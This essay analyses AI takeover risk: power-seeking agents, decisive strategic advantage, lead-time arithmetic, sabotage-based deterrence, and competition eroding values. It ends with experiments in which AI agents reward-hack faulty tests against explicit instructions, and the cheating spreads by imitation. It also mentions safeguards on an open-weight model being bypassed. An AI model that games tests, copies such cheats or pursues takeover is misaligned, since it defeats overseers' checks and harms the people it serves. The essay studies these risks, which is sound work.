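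Thorstad draws the same distinction in his 2024 paper. He cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, and says that anyone who thinks a superintelligence would lack moral motivation has to argue for it. That is reasonable, but it is also reasonable to ask for evidence that the motivation is there. GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence because it describes what the model would do in an imaginary situation. The promise-breaking test by Højmark and colleagues is more informative. In that test, whether a late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded, although it presumably understood the promise equally well in either case.

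The way a model learns may affect how closely its motives follow its understanding. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib, argues that language models have broadly human-like goals because they learned by imitating human text. But developers train models to reason by rewarding correct answers however the models reach them, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero was trained, and this could make models less human-like again.

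Human-like goals aren't necessarily safe either. The commentary points out that people are fairly well aligned with each other and still fight wars over scarce resources. It proposes giving sufficiently capable AI systems some basic legal rights, such as owning property and making contracts, so that they have more to gain from cooperating with people.

### How many agents, and how much power?

Thorstad's strongest claim is about "a wide range" of agents, but a catastrophe might require only a few. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) assumes only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. If developers built 100 systems and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being dangerously ambitious, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of at least one such system. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance of the first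 superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. So even if critics are right that most agents wouldn't seek catastrophic amounts of power, that doesn't show that the risk is small.

The agents might also displace humanity without wanting total control. Farmers who clear a forest usually just want to make a living, but the animals still lose their home. Bales and colleagues note that AI systems are easy to copy, that large numbers of them could cooperate, and that people may voluntarily hand them power because they are useful. Millions of very capable systems could do a lot of damage even if each wanted only a moderate amount of resources. Assuming moderate wants is weaker than assuming Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though the argument still requires the systems to give too little weight to what happens to people.

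Greater capability also changes the downsides of seeking power. Some people expect these to be small for a superintelligence, but Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about its desires. His reply holds for downsides such as violating scruples or losing time for calculating pi, but not for the risk of failure, because a more capable agent is more likely to succeed whatever its desires are. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success. An AI with equally bad goals might do better by cooperating if it expected to lose, so the danger depends partly on how much power everyone else has.

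## Will one actor take control, or will several hold each other in check?

An AI that wants more power than people would willingly give it would have to overcome resistance from everyone else. It could do so if it had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control. A company or government could also hold such a lead, and any holder might never use it. A singleton, meaning a single decision-making authority at the highest level, could also form without such a lead if the main powers agreed to merge.

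### Routes to a singleton

In most stories of AI takeover, one project gains a runaway lead through recursive self-improvement. Bostrom adds that the leader could then use its technology to stop others from catching up, especially in the areas that matter most for its security.

Conquest doesn't require self-improving AI. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent, roughly where the United States and China are, to something like 95 per cent. That looks too high. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76 per cent, which would still be an enormous lead. Stagnation elsewhere could have the same effect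 more slowly. If one bloc grew at 3 per cent a year while the rest of the world stood still, its relative size would increase tenfold in about 78 years.

Governments could also create a singleton on purpose. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and Bostrom thinks another catastrophe could build support for something stronger. Existing bodies have little power to enforce their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, Assadi's example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is seeking a bomb, but can't make the country stop. Assadi also warns against looking only at existing institutions. Someone in the year 600 asking whether one state would ever rule all of the Middle East and North Africa would have considered Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

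Finally, advanced AIs might come to act as one agent through bargaining. Assadi treats war as a failure of bargaining, since two sides that agreed on who would probably win could settle on terms that reflect those odds and avoid the losses of fighting. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B on average, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70. States often fail to reach such deals because they can't prove how strong they are without giving away secrets, and because nobody can hold them to their promises. AIs might overcome both problems if they could inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals. If an unbreakable deal covered everyone with serious power, the parties, which might not include humans,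 would form a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which can contain many agents with different aims.

History doesn't settle how likely either outcome is. Bostrom extrapolates from the long growth of political units, but Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

### Bostrom's case and Christiano's reply

Bostrom's case for a runaway lead starts from the crossover, his term for the point when an AI takes over most of the work of improving itself, according to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on his 2014 book. Before then, most of the improvement comes from the outside world, so rivals should improve at a similar pace.

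*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's argument about whether the leading AI project would stay ahead of its rivals. In past technological races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence took decades, rivals would have time to catch up, and if it took days, the leader could finish before anyone else started. Bostrom argues that the leader might also win at intermediate speeds. A rival could begin its climb before the leader finished and still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence, because progress would keep accelerating.

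In a reply that Grace published alongside the summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. It also usually does better by selling its invention than by hoarding it. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That would give it the output of a $10 trillion economy, about an eighth of the world economy at the time. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

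One commenter objected that a project could take control without outproducing the world, either by concentrating on overpowering the world's armies or by stealing what it needed. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm seize theirs.

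A larger team would need a much smaller jump. A company that spends $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold increase to reach the same $10 trillion. But Christiano's point about spreading still applies. Grace notes that AI as a whole could become far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people would control different copies.

### What is a three-month lead worth?

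Suppose two projects improve at the same exponential rate. Their capability, which we can think of as the amount of useful research they can do, doubles every d months, and one project is L months ahead. Then

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
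| Month | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Week | 20 times | about 8,000 times | about 67 million times |

A three-month lead is a minor commercial advantage if capability doubles every year, but possibly a decisive one if it doubles every week. The ratio between the leader's capability and its rival's stays the same as long as both grow at the same exponential rate. If the leader starts out 1.2 times as capable, it will still be 1.2 times as capable ten years later.

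The doubling time depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes and how much it increases capability. If a round takes c months and multiplies capability by m, an AI with a lead of L months is m^(L/c) times as capable as its rival. Training a new model from scratch can take months. If it takes three months and doubles capability, a three-month lead makes the leader twice as capable. With the same lead, an AI that could improve itself by 10 per cent every week without retraining would be about 3.5 times as capable. Even a very intelligent AI might find it hard to shorten the cycle if it has to wait for chips, electricity or the results of long experiments.

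The sums change if growth itself accelerates. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability would then become infinite at some finite date T. If the follower traces the same curve L months later, the ratio at time t is

1 + L/(T − t)

With a three-month lead, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as its rival a year before T, 4 times a month before, and about 92 times on the last day. This is the situation Bostrom has in mind, where a small lead becomes huge even though the leader does nothing its rival won't do three months later.

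No real quantity grows to infinity, so the curve has to flatten somewhere. If both projects run into the same limit, the follower reaches it three months after the leader, and the leader's advantage disappears. The leader therefore has about as long as its original lead to use that advantage, unless it spends the time holding the follower back.

Improvement could also get harder over time. If capability grows with the square of the time since a project began, a leader with a three-month head start is 1.8 times as capable as its rival one year into its own project, but only 1.1 times as capable after five years. Scaling laws for language models give some evidence of diminishing returns, since each further equal cut in prediction error takes a larger increase in computing power. Steady progress over the past decade doesn't show that AI could keep up the pace by itself, because the field's supply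 of money, chips and researchers was growing too. But these trends describe research led by people, and could be a poor guide to what happens after the crossover.

### From capability to control

A leader also has to turn its capability into power over others before they catch up. The essay *the free world must prevail* argues that superintelligence could advance military technology by decades very quickly, and uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people.

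Military research would have to run at 100 times its normal speed to turn a three-month lead into a 25-year one. Production would have to speed up too, since the coalition won with aircraft and tanks that factories had already built. A leader in a hurry might do better to sabotage its rivals. A cyberattack could delete a competitor's models in days, or introduce small faults that take months to find. Getting rich enough to buy up the world's computing power, or winning enough elections to ban competing projects, would probably take years.

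Whether one actor can take control depends heavily on whether attack is easier than defence. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. When weak states can do unbearable damage, a would-be conqueror needs much more than a big economic lead. Conversely, Assadi adds, if only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without becoming any richer.

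The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not become a singleton. Commenters under Grace's summary disagreed about why. One doubted that the lead was ever decisive, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942 and could have survived the loss of a few cities. Another suggested that the United States wouldn't have accepted even a 50 per cent chance of ruling the world if the alternative was destruction. But Bostrom expects a superintelligence with a decisive advantage to be more likely than a group of humans to use that advantage, so the American example is only mildly reassuring.

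Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues from historical cases that gradual progress doesn't rule out a decisive lead. When people discussing Grace's summary debated how a few hundred Spaniards had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, some pointed out that disease and large numbers of local rebels had helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have local help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. Having many powers in the world offers little protection if an outsider can turn them against each other.

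### How large are the leads now?

The best public evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before a given date a publicly available closed model first matched the leading open-weight models' scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases and shrinks when a new model comes out, so Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights became public in November.

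Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In hacking skills the lag is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives that figure for October 2026. Earlier in the year, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

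Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It finds that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months and that closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. This is a useful commercial lead, but nowhere near enough to take over the world. Open models also double their task length faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though extrapolating from two short trends is unreliable.

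The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models is better evidence of how quickly capabilities spread than of how far ahead the leading company is. It leaves out unreleased models, as Raschka says, so the true lead could be longer. But the leading company's closest rival is often another company with closed models, which could be only weeks behind.

In one recent case, a lead in AI cyber capabilities gave defenders some time but didn't give anyone lasting control. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that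 an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Epoch AI later reported that the same model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

Whether that continues depends on AI self-improvement, for which the evidence is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in November, *The News International* reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader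 at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

These statements are compatible. AI could be doing a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, leaving the overall pace about the same. Kavukcuoglu might also have had more recent work in mind. The lead-time calculation depends on how long capability takes to double. If that time stays the same while AI does more of the research, a three-month lead gives no more of an advantage than it used to.

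### Could rivals hold a leader in check?

The oldest reason to expect a balance is that the weak can combine against the strong. Napoleon repeatedly defeated European powers one or two at a time, but lost to a coalition of nearly all of them in 1813 and 1814. If power adds up, a leader 1.2 times as strong as each of its rivals will lose to any two of them, and a leader eight times as strong will lose to nine. A leader 8,000 times as strong would defeat any realistic coalition. The case for a lasting balance therefore depends on the same growth rates as the case for a runaway lead.

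Coalitions also have to form in time. Their members must notice the threat, trust each other and refuse any separate deal the leader offers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang suggested another way to restrain a leader. They argue that if one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The sabotage could start with covert interference in training runs and escalate to cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. Since every major power could expect this, none would have much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

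The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, but the threats work differently. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish a country after it attacks. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes, because afterwards it may be too late. The rival therefore has to judge how close the leader is and act on that judgement. Let q be the chance that the leader will take control if left alone, V the loss to the rival if that happens, s the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and C the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. On a simple calculation, the rival should act if

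s × q × V > C

If, for example, V is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 20, the rival should act once it thinks the leader has more than a 40 per cent chance of taking control. A leader that knows this has a reason to stop short of that point, and if it does stop, deterrence has worked.

But the leader can also try to change the numbers. If it spreads its computing over many well-defended sites until sabotage has only a 20 per cent chance of working, the left-hand side can never exceed 20, and the threat disappears. It can also hide its progress so that the rival underestimates q. This may be easier than hiding a missile programme, because a breakthrough in algorithms needn't show up on satellite photographs. There is also no obvious line for the leader to cross, because every successful AI company is using AI to improve its models, and a rival can't bomb data centres over every small improvement.

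The rival can instead overestimate q and start a war to stop something that wasn't going to happen. And if the leader has nuclear weapons, C may be so large that nobody believes the threat of a missile strike. Covert sabotage is a more believable threat, but it mostly just delays a project, since a project that loses a training run can start another.

AI could also undermine existing nuclear deterrence. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on the proposal, mentions drone swarms, decisive cyber weapons and new kinds of electromagnetic pulse, as well as weapons nobody has thought of yet. A state facing a superintelligent opponent would not know what its opponent could do, so it could not be sure its usual threats still worked.

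Deterrence can still be useful if progress is gradual and easy to observe. States will then have many chances to warn each other and back down, and even a fairly unreliable threat may discourage an open bid for control. Deterrence is weakest when progress is fast and secret, which is also when a decisive lead is most likely.

### What would a lasting balance need?

People sometimes restrain themselves without a ruler forcing them to. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, tried to prevent overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everybody got a turn at the good ones. They enforced the rules themselves. On a much larger scale, governments cooperated to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

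The fishers could easily see if someone was in the wrong spot. Governments would find it harder to check whether a rival was secretly training a more powerful AI, though technology might help. Assadi mentions cryptographic methods that let one party prove a fact to another without revealing anything else. If these worked for AI projects, a state could show it was keeping to a limit without handing over its models. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, would help leaders show they meant what they said.

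A balance also has to survive changes in who is ahead. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay about a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, compares the leader to the United States in 1947, when the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. The leader is tempted to use its advantage while it lasts, and the runner-up to act before the leader can. For example, if the United States were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider striking American data centres.

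The strength of those temptations depends on how much of an advantage both sides think a three-month lead gives. If they expect capability to double every year, the runner-up would be risking a war over a leader only about 1.2 times as capable. If they expect it to double every week, waiting could mean permanent defeat. A false belief in very fast growth could therefore break a balance that would otherwise have held, while a runner-up that wrongly expected slow growth could fail to act before the leader won.

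The balance also lasts only as long as rivals keep up. A steady three-month gap might be harmless for decades, until someone finds a faster method of self-improvement and keeps it secret. Stealing a copy of the leader's model can close the gap immediately, but the thief will fall behind again without enough chips to build the next one. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom finds that when developers share their work freely, the short-term effects are mostly good for society and the longer-term strategic effects are complex. Sharing narrows the gap between leader and follower, which makes a takeover by one actor harder, but it also leaves every project less time to work on safety before a rival overtakes it.

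## Does lasting competition wear away what people value?

If rivals hold each other in check for a very long time, none of them can take over or safely stop competing. Assadi calls one possible result an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

### A change nobody chose

His main historical example is farming. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming peoples grew more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture humanity's worst mistake. Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody decided on it, and Stone Age people had no way to decide together.

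Assadi describes two ways this could happen again. Technology might stop advancing, so that whichever practices win at that level of technology stay dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change what the competitors want. Digital minds could be easy to copy and edit, and those that focused harder or were more afraid of underperforming would be the ones to spread. They might lose traits that no longer helped them, as whales lost their feet. Anyone who later gained the power to choose the future would choose with values that competition had already altered.

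This seems far-fetched today because countries can keep disadvantageous practices for decades. Many, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi gives two reasons to think this freedom may not last. People now have far more wealth than they need to survive, but population growth could eventually use up the surplus if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth. Technology also changes conditions too quickly for the most competitive practices to take over, but they would have plenty of time to do so if technology stabilized.

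An evolutionary future needn't be bad, since competition also produced much of what is good about the present. Assadi uses Allan Dafoe's term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve. By this standard, a pleasant future could still count as an existential catastrophe if the best possible future were many times better.

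### What could stop the pressure?

Assadi thinks any of three conditions might let people choose their future. A world government could ban practices that win in competition but that nobody wants. Strong coordination could do the same without one. If defence were much easier than attack, a group could live as it liked and ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders kept their hunter-gatherer way of life partly because, for most of history, farmers had no ships that could reach them.

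Coordination depends on keeping promises. Assadi mentions a proposal that countries deposit large sums when they sign a treaty and forfeit them if they break it. Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce a deal whatever either side later wanted. But each side would have to trust the other's engineers. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write software for nuclear inspections that looked trustworthy but wasn't. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Assadi also doubts that AIs will necessarily find it easy to prove their intentions to each other. If they resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about themselves from their code than we learn about ourselves from a brain scan.

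Agreement would be easier if everyone wanted similar things. Rich people usually value an extra dollar less than poor people do, so growing wealth could make fighting less attractive if future minds share this trait. Moral and political views might also converge if most disagreements turn out to be about facts, if there are moral truths that people can discover, or if careful reflection leads different people to the same values. Assadi claims only that each of these is possible, not that any is likely.

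### A lower bound and its premise

If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without any of the three conditions, its probability must be at least the probability that all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the others)

The vertical bar means "given". Someone who puts each of these probabilities at 50 per cent gets a lower bound of 12.5 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, they would have to be more than 96 per cent sure that one condition fails while leaving the others at 50 per cent, or about 79 per cent sure that each one fails. Assadi argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility needs some quite confident beliefs about the distant future, but he doesn't argue for any particular figure.

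These probabilities assume that humanity doesn't go extinct or lose control to AI first. If there is a 20 per cent chance that one of these happens, the 12.5 per cent becomes 10 per cent.

The calculation depends heavily on the premise that, when all three conditions are absent, competition is certain to take the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. If the chance is only 40 per cent, those cases contribute 5 percentage points instead of 12.5. The other 87.5 per cent of cases also carry some risk, because a world government might not use its power, or might not know enough about the long-run effects of its decisions to choose well. If the chance of an evolutionary future in those cases is 10 per cent, they add 8.75 percentage points and the total is 13.75 per cent. If it is 2 per cent, the total is 6.75 per cent, well below the supposed minimum.

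So it matters a great deal whether unrestrained competition really does wear away what people value.

### Races that agreement can end

Joe Carlsmith expanded his keynote on "Locusts" at the first post-AGI workshop into a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He asked whether goodness, by which he meant such things as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak, can compete. Even if developers solved the problem of aligning AI, he said, good values might lose because of how they lead their holders to act. He set aside whether human workers can compete with machines, because AIs might do the work on behalf of human values, much as a security guard protects children on behalf of their parents.

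Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two kinds of competition. In one, everyone ends up worse off than necessary. Suppose 100 star systems are within reach of two civilisations. If both expand slowly, they get 50 each. A civilisation that races burns 30 per cent of its share as fuel. If only one races, it takes 80 systems and has the equivalent of 56 left, while the other gets 20. If both race, they take 50 each and have the equivalent of 35 left.

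| | Other expands slowly | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| You expand slowly | You keep 50 | You keep 20 |
| You race | You keep 56 | You keep 35 |

Each civilisation does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets 35 instead of the 50 it would get if both went slowly. A binding agreement to go slowly would solve the problem. Arms races often work the same way, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about them because nobody wants the waste.

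Even without a binding agreement, repeated dealings can help. Suppose the civilisations expect to face the same choice again, and each threatens to race forever if the other cheats. A civilisation that cheats gains 6 now but loses 15 in every later round. As long as the chance of another round is always above about 29 per cent, keeping the deal is the better choice. But a race for unclaimed territory may happen only once.

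### Rivals who want only growth

In the other kind of competition, the rivals want incompatible things and there may be no deal to make. Whether good values would be at an inherent disadvantage depends on whether agents who hold them can copy any competitor's strategy. The claim that they can is called the strategy-stealing assumption, after a mathematical argument about games. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a guaranteed way of winning, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the winning strategy themselves. Paul Christiano brought the idea into discussions of AI in 2019.

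An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that wants to fill it with paperclips both need energy, materials and protection from attack, so they can behave identically until it is time to use what they have gathered. Neither has an obvious advantage, and if racing each other wastes resources, both have a reason to stop.

Carlsmith's locusts are different because they want resources only for further growth. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. The paperclip maker wouldn't do that, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. An agreement to slow down would require the locusts to give up growth, the one thing they care about. Others could perhaps persuade them to slow down, but only by giving them more room to grow, which would make them stronger later.

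A small advantage in growth is enough to take over nearly all resources if it lasts. Suppose growth-only agents start with 1 per cent of the world's resources and expand at 2 per cent a year, while everyone else spends a little on other things and expands at 1.8 per cent. The growth-only agents will hold half of all resources after about 2,300 years and 99 per cent after about 4,600. In an economy of digital minds that grew 100 times faster, reaching these shares would take about 23 and 46 years. The calculation assumes that there is always room to expand and that nobody fights back, which are both doubtful.

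Carlsmith lists several other ways in which good values might be at a disadvantage:

- Moral limits: good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when their rivals will.
- Harmful methods: the winning strategy might itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Free societies have done well for roughly a century, which is a short test.
- Special weaknesses: good agents may have to protect fragile human beings.
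- Changing values: agents who don't mind what their successors want can save the cost of making sure that they want the right things.
- Persuasion: some values may be easier to spread than others, whatever their merits.
- Caution: agents who stop to think may lose to agents who act first, even if the hasty ones would regret it on reflection.

When an audience member pressed him, Carlsmith admitted that the argument was a little unfair, because he could pick the rival from every value system imaginable, and almost any set of values would lose to one of them. The danger is real only if such rivals appear and nobody stops them while they are small.

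In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that evolution will lead our descendants, whether biological or artificial, to value having more descendants directly and abstractly. People now have children for various reasons, many of which stop leading to children when circumstances change. A simple desire for more descendants would keep producing them in almost any environment, so selection should favour it given enough time. Hanson says he has long been used to the idea, though he can see why others find it disturbing.

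### Compete now, enjoy the results later

Far-sighted agents could copy even the locusts, expanding as fast as possible and devoting almost nothing to what they care about until the race was over. They could then begin enjoying life. Assadi credits the researcher Carl Shulman with an early version of this argument. Shulman pointed out that a self-replicating space probe would already have to carry an enormous amount of information, so adding instructions to create happy lives at the end might slow it by only a trillionth. While the locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the far-sighted agents would fall behind by about a hundredth of a light year, far less than an unlucky collision along the way would set them back.

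Even that tiny handicap would eventually decide the competition if space were infinite, but the universe is expanding, so only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable. Shulman also noted that digital minds can check redundant copies of their instructions for errors, so they should mutate much less than living things do. Selection might therefore not have enough time to produce the outcome Hanson predicts.

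Christiano argued in 2013 that the future would probably be much more altruistic than the present, because people who care about the long run have more reason to build lasting influence than people who care mainly about themselves. *Should we expect the future to be good* disputes all three premises of his argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if it ends. To stop racing and enjoy its galaxy, a civilisation must be able to defend it. If attack is easier than defence, it will have to keep arming itself for as long as locusts are around, and they won't agree to disarm.

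Distance might help defenders. An attacker has to send forces across a vast gap, while whoever arrived first can use local resources. Assadi adds that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and concluded that ignoring the locusts would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. But the commenter also noted that the most efficient giant structures might be easy targets, and that a chain reaction which destroyed whole regions of space would change this assessment. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. The physics is too uncertain to rely much on either figure, and a 20 per cent loss would still be enormous.

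### What has competition produced so far?

The blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" is the best-known expression of the fear of competition. Hanson objected that Alexander had no empirical or theoretical proof that competition would force our descendants to give up everything they value. Competition has been going on for four billion years, and creatures with brains have existed for at least half a billion. Hanson judges that those creatures' lives have, on average, been worth living. He also thinks people should tolerate some change in values. If our descendants communicated by text and gradually lost interest in music, he wouldn't consider it a terrible future, and certainly not one worth desperate gambles to prevent.

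Hanson is right that nobody has proved the gloomy forecast. But people evolved through competition, so they like much of what it produced, while a hunter-gatherer shown the first farming villages might have disliked them. It is also hard to know whether most animals' lives have been worth living. No competitor in those four billion years could copy an adult mind in seconds or redesign it to want something else.

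Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, gives a more detailed reason for hope. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet a great many kinds survive rather than a single best one. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be the best at everything. When one type becomes common, others gain more by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. If it applied to AIs, a strategy such as growing as fast as possible would work less well as more of them adopted it.

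Millidge argues that many human values came from competition. A group that works together can beat individuals who fight each other, so selection favoured affection and friendship. Anger helps people punish cheats, and curiosity helps them find better ways of doing things. Cultures then turned these tendencies into ideas such as honour, duty and justice, which they could teach to children. A society of AIs might develop similar values for the same reasons.

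Competition leads agents to develop cooperative values only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, so that several of them can restrain a bully. They also need opportunities to gain from working together, a way to communicate, and memories good enough for reputations to matter. Limited computing power matters too. "Do not steal" is a useful rule partly because people can't calculate exactly when stealing would benefit them. An AI that could make that calculation might cooperate almost all the time without having anything we would call values.

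AIs might cooperate better than people. Millidge suggests that they could exchange thoughts directly, check each other's minds for signs of deceit and remember a betrayal for centuries. They might also merge into larger minds, as single cells once combined into animals, which could produce a singleton. But an AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers have less to trade than two people with many interests. Some AIs might also become far stronger than the rest, though a coalition could still restrain them.

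This is a good argument against expecting a single, lifeless winner, but it is less reassuring about what happens to humans. If cooperation develops among agents of roughly equal power, humans may be left out of it once AIs are much more capable. People cooperate with each other remarkably well, but that has done little to protect factory-farmed chickens. Diversity isn't enough to protect humans either, since a thousand species of AI could all be indifferent to them.

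Carlsmith thinks even a world of locusts might contain something worthwhile. Building spaceships takes intelligence, and any mind complex enough to understand itself might be conscious. There could be endless variety and invention. He compares such a future to nature today, which some people find wonderful and others horrifying. But he thinks nobody should simply let competition run unrestrained, because the result could plausibly be very bad.

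### Cheating among AI agents

Some experiments show how bad behaviour can spread through groups of AI agents, though over minutes rather than generations. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. Agents were forbidden to write code to fool the test and told to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An honest agent therefore couldn't pass, so the setup is a small example of competition in which moral limits are a disadvantage.

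Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams that could read a shared record of their members' work, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this early cheating to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

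In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem (70 per cent compared with 32 per cent), even though the record for that problem was empty.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. No work was labelled as accepted or rejected. Where the honest agents kept quiet, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

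These results provide strong evidence about imitation but little about long-run selection. Selection requires successful agents to leave more copies of themselves. In these experiments, the models' weights never changed, and no model became more common because it cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The habit also faded quickly. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous one's notes, the gap on the next problem shrank to 39 per cent against 32. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

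The experiments also support Millidge's view that groups can enforce rules. In teams where one member had cheated and the record didn't show whether the work was accepted, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted a cheat, warnings worked much less well, and 82 per cent of agents still copied it.

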